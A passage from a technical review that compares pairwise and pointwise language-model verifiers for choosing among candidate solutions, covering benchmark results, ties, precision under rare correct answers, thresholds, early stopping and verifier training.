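| CodeContests, 165 problems | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5, 279 problems | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5, 279 problems | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Lite, 300 issues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 15 |

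On CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.1% of problems (109) when it rated candidates separately and 73.3% (121) when it compared them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B and a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B showed similar trends, though the researchers tested the reasoning version only on LiveCodeBench and with eight candidates.

Over the two programming sets, the two models together solved 59 more problems in 888 selections. The selections are not fully independent because both models were given the same problems, but a gain that large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

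It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from putting two candidates in one prompt, because the verifier also reads each candidate six times on average. In the earlier model where half of the error variance recurs, averaging six judgements per candidate instead of using one raises the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct from about 67% to about 79%, if four of the 16 candidates are correct. This 12-point gain is larger than any in the table and involves no comparison between candidates.

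V1-Infer also beat random pairing, so some of its lead over separate ratings belongs to the tournament rather than to the pairwise prompt.

On SWE-bench Lite, returning the first patch in the list, with no verifier, resolved 79 of the 300 issues. Choosing by separate ratings resolved 85, and choosing by comparison resolved 100. In one of the three printed cases where comparison succeeded and ratings failed, Django's error message for an invalid duration described the wrong format. The first patch added a help text with the right format but left the message unchanged, while the patch chosen by comparison also corrected the message. As in the other two cases, the ratings probably tied, so list order determined the choice.

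Separate ratings can also fail without a tie. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to cut a sequence into three parts so that the counts of distinct values in each part add up to the largest possible total. Two of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 16 programs were correct, but they got ratings of 4 and 3, while a wrong program got the top rating of 6. V1-Infer ranked a correct program first. However, the printed version of that program builds a new set for every possible pair of cuts, which would be far too slow for the 300,000 numbers that the problem allows. Either the printed code differs from the code that ran, or slow programs can pass the tests.

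### When both methods get 64 calls

In their matched test, Singh and colleagues gave each method a total of 64 calls, so the pointwise verifier rated 32 candidates once each. Averaged over the programming sets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 33% of the problems with pointwise ratings and about 45% with pairwise comparisons.

That gap of 12 points is larger than the gap with equal pools, which is strange because the pointwise method now had twice as many candidates to choose from. With 16 candidates each, pairwise comparison led by 6.7 points on CodeContests and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench-v5. Its largest reported lead over the pointwise method was 10 points, so its average lead across the three programming sets was at most 7. The pointwise method must then have solved at least about 38% of the problems with 16 candidates. Doubling the pool seems to have lowered its score by around five points.

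A good verifier should choose correctly more often when the pool is larger. Even a verifier that gives most programs 10/10 should do no worse, since an arbitrary pick from the tied programs is right about as often as before. A loss suggests that the highest ratings are misleading on some problems. If few programs get a 10, doubling the pool makes it more likely that a wrong program gets one. The published averages are approximate, so some of the loss may be noise.

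Extra candidates look like a poor use of this verifier's calls, and rating the original 16 repeatedly might have narrowed the gap.

### Gains by difficulty

The same study reports that comparison helps most on hard problems. GPT-OSS-20B wrote and judged 16 programs for each LiveCodeBench-v6 problem. With 48 comparisons, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 63.9% on the hard problems and by 15.4 points on the medium ones. Pass@1 on the easy problems was already 99.3%, which left little room for improvement.

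These gains are measured against Pass@1, not against separate ratings. Any verifier with some skill, pairwise or pointwise, would gain least where nearly every candidate is correct. A builder can use the figures to decide where selection is worth the extra compute, but they don't show that difficulty favours one form over the other.

### Short-answer mathematics

On HMMT 2025, comparison beat separate ratings by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Singh and colleagues do not give the number of problems, but the smallest number that can produce both figures is 30, which would make the gains three problems and two. If comparison solved every problem that the ratings solved, plus three more, a sign test on the 3–0 split gives a p-value of 0.25, so even the larger gain is weak evidence by itself. Singh and colleagues also do not include majority vote among the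 baselines.

Kwok and colleagues later compared separate ratings, V1-Infer and their own method. Like V1-Infer, their method is pairwise, but it uses expected ratings instead of written ones.

| Method | Verification budget for N candidates | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no selection | 0 | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Separate ratings | N | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
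| V1-Infer | 3N | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| Expected ratings in pairs | 2N | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

V1-Infer's lead over separate ratings on SWE-bench Lite is 1.3 points here, or about four issues, compared with 15 issues in the original study. If the methods had different outcomes on about 50 of the 300 issues, chance would typically move the lead by about seven issues in either direction, so a true lead of around ten issues, or three points, would fit both results.

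On AIME the lead is 2.7 points. If the test used one year's 30 problems, that lead is less than one problem, and expected ratings lead separate ratings by two problems. The HMMT lead of 9.8 points is again about three problems.

The budgets also differ. With 16 candidates, the pointwise verifier would read each one once, V1-Infer six times, and the method in the last row four times. That method matched or beat V1-Infer with fewer comparisons, which suggests that finer scores help a verifier that already compares candidates. The table has no row for expected ratings with one candidate per prompt, so we can't tell whether reaching 90.0% on AIME required comparison.

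In a different test, Singh and colleagues used the verifier during recursive self-aggregation, a method in which a model repeatedly reads small groups of its own solutions and writes a new solution from each group. They ran it on AIME 2025 with 16 solutions at a time, in groups of four. After every two rounds, the verifier kept the best eight solutions, and the model drew its next groups from those.

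With pairwise judgement, accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, or 28 of 30 problems. Aggregation without a verifier took longer to reach a similar result. With pointwise judgement, accuracy rose more slowly over elapsed time than with no verifier. The ratings took time to produce, and the solutions they picked out evidently weren't good enough to make up for it. Both final accuracies are again based on 30 problems, so the speed of improvement is more informative than the last few percentage points.

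### Written proofs

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about which form works better for selecting proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues found that a tournament over all pairs selected better proofs than judging each proof separately. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues found that separate grades on a seven-point scale beat a tournament.

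Mahdavi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two studies by running both methods on selection sets from each, with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B as verifiers. Their tournament compared every pair of proofs once and returned the proof with the most wins. Their pointwise method scored each proof by averaging 32 judgements, which were either yes-or-no verdicts or seven-point grades.

| | Set from Ma and colleagues (ProofBench) | Set from Dekoninck and colleagues (OPC) |
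|---|---|---|
| Problems | 29 | 60 |
| Proofs per problem | 16, by OpenAI's o3 | 8, by OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Calls per problem, all pairs | 120 | 28 |
| Calls per problem, separate judgements | 512 | 256 |

Whether pairwise or pointwise judgement did better depended on the data set and the verifier. The results also varied so much from run to run that the researchers repeated every experiment with eight random seeds.

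The small size of the ProofBench set could explain much of the conflict. It has 29 problems, so each is worth 3.4 points. Only 14 of them have a correct proof (graded at least 6 out of 7) among the 16, so the two forms can differ in correctness on at most 14 problems. The smallest lead that reaches the usual 5% level in a sign test is six wins and no losses, or 21 points. Running more seeds averages out the verifier's randomness but doesn't add problems. The OPC set is about twice as large, with 60 problems, but an accuracy near 50% on it still has a standard error of more than six points.

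The comparison also depends on how a study measures success. Seven-point grades beat yes-or-no verdicts on the 15 ProofBench problems without a correct proof, where a verifier can at most pick the least bad one. A study will therefore make seven-point grades look better if it reports the average grade of the selected proofs than if it counts correct selections.

Another likely cause is the number of judgements. A study that averages only a few pointwise judgements per proof puts the pointwise method at a disadvantage, because a tournament already includes some averaging. Each proof takes part in 15 comparisons when there are 16 proofs and in seven when there are eight.

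The prompt and the model can also affect the result. Mahdavi and colleagues used one default prompt for yes-or-no verdicts. On their 204 competition proofs, 46% of the proofs that GPT-OSS-120B accepted with this prompt were correct, compared with 23% for the smaller Qwen3-30B. Both models accepted at least 99% of the correct proofs. Separate verdicts from such a lenient verifier are little help in choosing which proof to keep, but comparing two proofs might still identify the one with the larger gap. Adding a reference proof or a marking scheme to the prompt did not help either form, and it made Qwen3-235B worse.

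The two forms reached similar results, but pointwise judgement took four to nine times as many calls. Each comparison call includes two proofs and may involve more reasoning, but probably not nine times as much. Comparison therefore seems more efficient, which the accuracy figures don't show. The advantage may be smaller than it seems, because the first few judgements of each proof help the most, so a pointwise run with eight judgements might have done nearly as well as one with 32.

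### Tasks without a checkable answer

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when an assistant appropriately uses what it knows about a user. In one scenario, a user first asks for online-only options and later says that a mix of online and in-person would be better. A reply that still excludes in-person options relies on a real but outdated preference. The benchmark has 403 scenarios, each with one appropriate reply and one with a planned error.

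When evaluators scored each reply separately, the appropriate reply got the higher score in 63.0% of the pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two replies directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. Reversing the order of the replies left 90.5% of the verdicts unchanged.

The gap of 26 points depends heavily on how ties count. Liu and colleagues appear to count them as failures. Half credit would raise the separate scores to 81.0%, which leaves a gap of eight points. The figures would also mean that the scores put the wrong reply ahead in only 1.1% of pairs, while direct comparison chose wrongly in 11%. (If the 63.0% already includes half credit, the scores ordered 45% of the pairs correctly and 19% wrongly, and the treatment of ties does not inflate the gap. The wording of the result makes this less likely.)

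If ties did count as failures, combining the two forms should work well. A system could score both replies and compare them directly only when the scores tie, which would happen in about 36% of pairs. If direct comparison made all its errors on tied pairs, it must have been right on 69% of them to reach 89.0% overall, and the combination would be right 88% of the time. If it made some of its errors on other pairs, it did better on the tied ones, and the combination would be right more than 88% of the time.

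Liu and colleagues warn against taking the 89.0% as evidence that the evaluators can judge a single reply, because the second reply supplies a contrast that is normally missing. This matters less for best-of-N selection, where other candidates are always available. A more serious problem for someone building a selection system is that the researchers matched the replies in each pair for style, completeness and factual accuracy. Ordinary candidates differ in many ways unrelated to the error, and those differences can mislead a pairwise verifier.

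In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) counted ties as half right, so they could not inflate the gap. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a control program must land a spacecraft on a pad. Yu collected 2,046 short text descriptions of flights, in 279 groups. Two models scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs of descriptions from the same group, and ranked whole groups with ties allowed. Yu checked these judgements against the simulator's own reward for the rest of the flight.

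| Judge | Separate scores | Pairs tied on scores | Direct comparison | Ranking the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 47% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 50% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

On the pairs that the judges compared directly, comparing candidates beat scoring them separately by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and by 9.9 points for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Yu fixed the analysis before running the test.

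Ties still matter here, because a tied score does not show which flight was better. The table's figures imply that separate scores were right on about 63% of untied pairs for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash. A finer score that ordered the tied pairs equally well would narrow the gap by about six points for Flash-Lite and five for Flash. These are upper limits, since tied pairs are probably harder than untied ones. For Flash, at least, comparison seems to have an advantage that finer scores would not remove.

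Yu notes that the gap is wider for the stronger judge. Flash ranked flights slightly better than Flash-Lite but scored them slightly worse, because it tended towards extreme scores, giving 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. With only two judges, both from the same family, this is more an observation about Flash than evidence of a trend among stronger judges.

All three methods had low accuracy, partly because of the simulator scores used as the reference. Both judges ranked pairs of flights almost perfectly when one had crashed, but they agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time when one lander had come to rest and the other had reached the time limit. In 76% of the flights that ran out of time, the lander was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The instructions asked for a lander at rest on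 the pad, so the judges had good reason to rate such flights highly. When two flights had nearly the same reward, every method was close to chance.

Ranking whole groups was about as accurate as comparing pairs and took far fewer calls. Ranking each group twice, with the descriptions in different orders, took 558 calls and covered all 6,792 pairs. Comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 13,584 calls. Group ranking works when the candidates are short descriptions, but it would be harder with long programs or records of an agent's work.

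### How much of the difference comes from ties

When a test on pairs counts tied ratings as failures, it exaggerates the advantage of pairwise over pointwise judgement. A selection test doesn't penalize ties this way, but coarse ratings can still hide differences that the verifier detected.

Pairwise comparison tends to beat pointwise scoring most clearly when the scores are single and coarse. The tests by Singh and colleagues, Yu, and Landesberg all used whole-number scores from one call. Guan and Du's test used separate approvals on five aspects, so a candidate's total could take only six values. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged 32 judgements, the lead disappeared, but proofs differ from code in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would use expected ratings or averages of several ratings from a pointwise verifier on the programming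 sets, with as many tokens as the tournament uses.

The table includes the direct comparisons from earlier sections. A range covers different models or data sets.

| Test | Better form | Lead in points | Part of the lead due to ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, Singh and colleagues | Pairwise | 4.3 to 8.6 | Not measured; many ratings of 10/10 |
| SWE-bench Lite, Singh and colleagues | Pairwise | 5.0 | Not measured; probable ties in all three printed failures |
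| SWE-bench Lite, Kwok and colleagues | Pairwise | 1.3 | Not measured |
| AIME and HMMT, Kwok and colleagues | Pairwise | 2.7 and 9.8 | Not measured |
| Mathematics and chess moves, Guan and Du | Pairwise | 3.2 to 8.0 | Not measured; only six possible scores |
| Proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues | Neither | None consistent | Probably little, after 32 judgements |
| Personalised replies, Liu and colleagues | Pairwise | 26.0 | About 18 points, if ties counted as failures |
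| Lunar Lander, Yu | Pairwise | 8.2 and 9.9 | At most about 6 and 5 points |
| Chat replies in pairs, Landesberg | Pairwise | 20 | About 16 points |
| Best of four chat replies, all pairs compared, Landesberg | Pointwise | 11 and 14 (recovery) | None; ties can only hurt the form that won |
| Ordinary chat pairs, Jeong and colleagues | Pairwise | 5.5 to 17.1 | Not measured; plain ratings |
| Adversarial chat pairs, Jeong and colleagues | Pointwise | 1.9 to 16.3 | Little; token probabilities prevent most ties |

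## Deciding whether any candidate is correct

A tournament always produces a winner, even when every candidate is wrong. Guan and Du's knockout returned a solution for all 93 HMMT problems, although on 53 of them none of the 16 candidates was correct. Their verifier can output "no preference", but that can mean the two solutions are equally good or equally bad, so it doesn't show that none of the candidates is correct.

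Ranking is enough when the system has to return something and a wrong answer is no worse than an empty one, as on most benchmarks. In other settings, it often isn't enough. A coding agent may do less harm by leaving a bug alone than by submitting a broken patch. A mathematician with a thousand attempted proofs has to decide which ones to read. A system that generates candidates in batches has to decide whether to stop or generate another batch. These decisions depend on whether a particular candidate is correct, and even the highest-ranked candidate may be wrong.

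Hit@1 can't measure how well a system decides whether any candidate is correct, because it assumes the system always returns its top candidate. Precision and recall for the class "correct" are more useful. F1 combines the two, but it counts a false acceptance and a false rejection equally, and in a real system one of them is usually much worse.

### Precision when correct candidates are rare

In a test by Mahdavi and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 wrong olympiad proofs, a false-positive rate of 14.6%. (The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%.) Suppose a verifier with this false-positive rate judges 1,000 candidates, of which 2% are correct, and accepts 90% of the correct ones.

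| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 143 | 837 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 161 accepted candidates are correct, so precision is about 11%. Precision would reach 50% only if the false-positive rate fell to 1.8%, and 90% only if it fell to 0.2%.

The 2% and the 90% are assumptions. The 14.6% is also uncertain, since seven out of 48 has a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 27%, so precision could be between 6% and 20%. The proofs covered only two problems, so the true uncertainty is larger.

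If GPT-5's errors were independent, taking the majority of five judgements would cut the false-positive rate to about 2.5% and raise precision to 45%, but majority voting didn't help in the actual test.

Accuracy hides the problem. The verifier in the table is right about 85.5% of the candidates, while one that rejected everything would be right about 98%. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, propose counting the work left for a person instead. If a share $p$ of the candidates is correct, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, the average number of accepted candidates that an expert must review for each correct one is

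$$1 + \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,t}$$

In the example, this is about nine candidates, compared with 50 if the expert reads them unfiltered. A verifier with 11% precision is therefore too imprecise to decide alone what to publish, but it reduces an expert's reading by more than four fifths.

### How the prompt moves the threshold

A verifier that writes "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues also tried their general and strict prompts on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3, again taking the majority of five verdicts.

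| Prompt | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Strict | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

These figures imply that the general prompt accepted about seven times as many wrong proofs as the strict one on the 204 competition proofs. The strict prompt lost 13% of the correct proofs, but it still looks like the better choice for most purposes.

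The strict prompt looks much worse on problems with a definite final answer, where it accepted fewer than one in six of the solutions that reached the right answer. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it accepted only 2% of them. Some of those rejections may be justified, since a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. Still, a team that chose the strict prompt for its results on proofs and then used it to filter final answers would have almost nothing to return.

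Judging each step separately has a similar effect. On another set of 429 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B had 73.6% precision and 78.5% recall when it judged whole proofs. When it judged every step and rejected a proof if any step failed, precision rose to 89.4% and recall fell to 36.4%. This rule rejects a correct proof if the model wrongly fails even one step, which is more likely when the proof is long.

Score thresholds don't transfer reliably between generators either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested 19 reward models on wrong answers that a small and a large Llama model gave to mathematics problems. When both generators had the same threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models passed a higher share of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did. A builder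 who upgrades the generator should therefore set the threshold again.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether a model or a person wrote the solution. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro used a marking scheme to grade solutions to school mathematics problems. Its grade differed from an expert's by two points or more on 12.8% of model-written solutions and 28.7% of students' solutions.

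### Setting a threshold for a reviewer

When correct candidates are rare, rejecting one may be worse than having to read several incorrect ones. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the share of correct solutions that the verifier may reject at, for example, 5%, and then try to reject as many incorrect solutions as possible.

Their baseline samples 16 verdicts on a solution and rejects it if the share of rejections passes a threshold. As with other repeated judgements, adding more votes eventually stops helping. Their alternative uses two prompts. With the first, the model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in successively smaller parts of it. With the second, the model sees the solution and a single proposed error, and judges 16 times whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts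 that any proposed error receives.

The table gives the share of incorrect solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

| Test set | GPT-OSS-120B, voting | GPT-OSS-120B, proposed errors | GPT-5-mini, voting | GPT-5-mini, proposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
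| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

If 2% of candidates were correct, the Putnam100 figures for GPT-OSS-120B would mean about 33 reviews per correct solution with voting and 16 with proposed errors. Proposing errors takes many more calls per solution, but it also did better on FirstProof-Eval at every token budget the researchers tried. Both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new problems, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test sets.

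When a model makes only one attempt at a task, filtering its output can easily lower the benchmark score. Iyengar tested a model that judges software patches on SWE-bench Verified. Submitting every first attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only patches the judge scored at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, so the filter discarded almost a quarter of the correct patches. But the benchmark counts a missing patch and a broken patch as equally bad. If a broken patch takes a maintainer an afternoon to deal with, the filter could still be worthwhile.

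### Why more candidates can stop helping

Suppose that the system judges each candidate separately, returns one of the accepted candidates at random, and returns nothing if the verifier accepts none. Iyengar shows that with $N$ candidates it returns a correct one with probability

$$\frac{tp}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any given candidate. The fraction $tp/s$ is the verifier's precision, and the rest is the chance that it accepts at least one candidate. More sampling raises only the second factor, so the success rate can never exceed the precision. For a single problem with the rates from the base-rate example, the formula gives:

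| Candidates | Pool contains a correct one | Returns a correct one | Returns a wrong one | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 14.3% | 83.9% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 5.6% | 44.8% | 49.6% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 10.5% | 83.5% | 6.0% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 11.2% | 88.8% | 0.0% |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 makes the pool far more likely to contain a correct candidate, but the system is hardly more likely to return one. On this problem, sampling mostly leads the system to return a wrong answer where it would otherwise have returned none.

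False rejections are less harmful in this respect. If $f$ is zero, the precision is 100% and the success rate approaches 100% as $N$ grows, even if the verifier rejects many correct candidates. The exception is a problem on which it rejects every correct solution. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between errors that cap the result and errors that only slow progress towards it.

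In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated the cap on accuracy using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They sampled programs until one passed HumanEval's tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. Because of the cap, a weak model can't match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's passing programs are.

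Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When this penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. This is because the models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

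For example, suppose the verifier above is used with a generator that is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 2% of the time on the rest. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −0.5, the average value per problem is 0.37 with one candidate, 0.42 with two and 0.33 with sixteen.

Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger generators pass HumanEval's tests more often, with the share that pass rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding from Stroebl and colleagues, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, then 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

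Extra judgements can also lower precision, if majority voting increases the acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts from a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and acceptance of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed shared mistakes. Final accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, where the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, nine verdicts improved accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

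When a system returns the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy depends on the verifier's precision at the top of its scale, which can be higher or lower than its average precision. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that picking the candidate with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single verdict per candidate. A larger pool is more likely to include a candidate that the verifier badly overrates. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that best-of-$N$ returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at $N = 32$ as at $N = 1$.

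### Stopping early

If the system returns a random accepted candidate, sampling after the first acceptance doesn't make the result more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulation on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as a fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the remainder on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. *ROC-n-reroll* similarly reports that sampling until the verifier accepts beat best-of-N at equal compute.

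Rho and Lee combine stopping with ranking. Their system generates a small batch of candidates, picks the best one and stops if it passes a threshold. Otherwise it generates another batch. If the budget runs out, the system can return nothing or send the question to a person.

A model trained only on comparisons can't supply the threshold, because its scores have no fixed zero. Rho and Lee therefore let the people who label the training data reject all the replies, and treat "none of these" as an option with a score of zero. A positive score then means that a labeller would probably prefer the reply to nothing. In their tests, a strict threshold cut unacceptable answers by 70% compared with best-of-N. A lenient one made generation 22% faster on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, which is very different from checking proofs.

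### Comparing first, then judging the winner

A system can choose a candidate by comparison and then ask for a verdict on the winner alone. This avoids much of the error shown in the table above, where the verifier judged sixteen candidates separately and so had sixteen chances to accept a wrong one.

Take the same problem and 16 candidates, and let the verifier choose the correct candidate in 80% of comparisons with an incorrect one. A knockout then returns a correct candidate about 12% of the time, mostly because 72% of pools don't contain one. One verdict on the winner, with the same error rates as before, gives these results:

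| Method, 16 calls each | Returns a correct one | Returns a wrong one | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts, random accepted candidate | 10.5% | 83.5% | 6.0% |
| Knockout, then one verdict on the winner | 11.0% | 12.8% | 76.2% |

The calculation assumes that errors in the comparisons are unrelated to errors in the verdict. This is optimistic, because a wrong proof that beats four rivals is probably more convincing than the average wrong proof. But even if the verifier accepted half of the wrong winners, the system would return a wrong answer 44% of the time, about half as often as with separate verdicts.

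After selecting a candidate, a system must judge it again to decide whether it is correct. A pointwise system that instead checks whether the highest of 16 scores passes a threshold reuses a score that was highest partly by luck. Since only one candidate needs a verdict, the system can collect several new judgements of it, preferably from different models or with different prompts. The knockout-plus-scoring hybrid of Mahdavi and colleagues already averages many judgements of each finalist, so it would need only a threshold on the winning average.

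Alternatively, the verifier can rate both candidates in each comparison on an absolute scale, as in Singh and colleagues' prompt. The system has to keep these ratings, because V1-Infer's win rates don't show how high they were. It could then return the winning candidate only if that candidate's average rating passes a threshold. The threshold should be set using ratings made in pairs, because a weak opponent may make a mediocre candidate look good.

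A prompt can also offer "none" alongside the candidates. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tests a rule that rejects a menu of three whenever the probability of "none" reaches a threshold, even if some candidate is more probable. The study sets the threshold using 20 problems, each in one version with the right answer on the menu and one without it. Anyone with labelled pools of candidates can set a threshold this way by deleting the correct candidates from some of the pools.

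### Using the verdict to write better candidates

If the verifier finds that every candidate is bad, it usually has reasons, and the generator can use them. Tomihari and Ichikawa built a system on this idea, which works in five steps:

1. Before it sees any candidate, the model lists conditions that a correct solution must satisfy.
2. It judges each candidate on each condition as satisfied, violated or unknown, and multiplies the resulting scores. It then compares the top two candidates directly, in both orders.
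3. If the best product is at least 0.5 and fewer than three judgements are unknown, the system returns the winner.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a repaired version of the winner, a repaired version of the runner-up and a new solution that takes a different approach. The system discards duplicates and, for code, programs that don't compile or that fail the public tests.
5. The verifier chooses among the original winner and the new candidates that remain, using the same conditions.

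The pairwise comparison selects the winner, and the absolute scores determine whether to continue. The 0.5 threshold is not a probability of correctness. Because the scores are multiplied, a candidate that scores 0.87 on each of five conditions falls just below it.

Tomihari and Ichikawa tested the system with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on eight benchmarks, and compared it with using Kwok and colleagues' method to select from the original pool. The system did better in nine of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, equally well in four and worse in three. Its largest gain was 4.0 points, or eight of 198 questions, for Qwen on GPQA Diamond.

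The results for the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with five initial candidates each, show where the gains came from.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no correct initial candidate | 117 | 215 |
| Solved among these | 18 | 7 |
| Problems with a correct initial candidate | 938 | 840 |
| Missed among these | 18 | 8 |
| Total solved | 938 | 839 |
| Solved by selection from the original pool | 924 | 829 |

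The second row shows the problems that no selector could have solved, 18 for Gemma and seven for Qwen. The new system solved these 18 with Gemma but four fewer of the other problems than ordinary selection did, for a net improvement of 14. With Qwen, the net improvement was ten problems, seven of them from the second row.

It isn't clear how much the verifier's criticism contributed. Three more ordinary samples would also have solved some of these problems, and the new candidates could be up to 8,192 tokens long, twice the limit for the initial ones. A fair control would generate three fresh candidates under the longer limit without showing the model any criticism.

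Gemma solved 938 problems. On 18 others, the verifier returned a wrong program even though a correct one had been in the pool from the start. Keeping those correct programs would have raised the total to 956.

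## Training a model to verify in either form

Most of the verifiers in the preceding sections are prompted general-purpose models. With enough examples, a builder can instead train a model to verify. The obvious training example is a candidate with a correctness label for a pointwise verifier, and two candidates with a preference between them for a pairwise verifier.

Labels carry more information than preferences. If 16 candidates for a problem are labelled and four are correct, they yield 48 correct–incorrect pairs. A preference doesn't yield labels, because the preferred candidate may also be wrong. But preferences are easier to collect for chat replies, which have no tests or answer key.

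The training signal doesn't have to take the same form as the prompt. A verifier can score two candidates in separate calls and be rewarded when the better one scores higher, so preferences are enough to train a pointwise judge. A verifier that reads two candidates together can also be rewarded for labelling each one correctly. *IRPM* (2026) takes the first approach, starting from the Bradley–Terry model, in which training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Because this training uses only comparisons, setting a threshold for rejecting a whole pool still requires labelled data.

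### Verdicts as text

Until 2024, most trained verifiers were classifiers that read a solution and output a number without writing anything. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to write the verdict. The model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" to match the label, and the system ranks candidates by the score of the "Yes" token. With this change alone, the verifiers did about as well as classifiers or slightly better.

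The larger gain came from having the verifier reason before giving a verdict, which it learned from written critiques. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro critique solutions to GSM8K problems and kept the critiques whose verdict matched the solution's label. A guessed verdict passes this filter half the time, so they also showed Gemini a correct reference solution while it wrote. The verifier they trained on these critiques, Gemma 2 9B, did not get the reference solutions.

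In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each before a discount, but the solution counts only $10 for both together. A classifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning verifier's score, averaged over 32 critiques, was 0.0015.

Selection with this verifier raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. These models are long out of date, and a plain classifier can produce much of the same kind of gain. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, Pass@1 was 37.9%, and selection raised accuracy to 50% with a classifier and 53.5% with the reasoning verifier.

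Zhang and colleagues also mixed correct solutions into the training data, so that the verifier learned to solve problems as well as judge them. This improved its judgement, although adding too many solutions made it worse. Training on critiques also raised Pass@N when the verifier wrote the solutions itself.

### The same preferences for both forms

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 preference pairs. In 5,000 pairs, the prompt is a mathematics problem and the rejected solution has a wrong final answer. The other 17,000 use requests people typed to a chatbot. A model altered each request, and the rejected reply answers the altered version.

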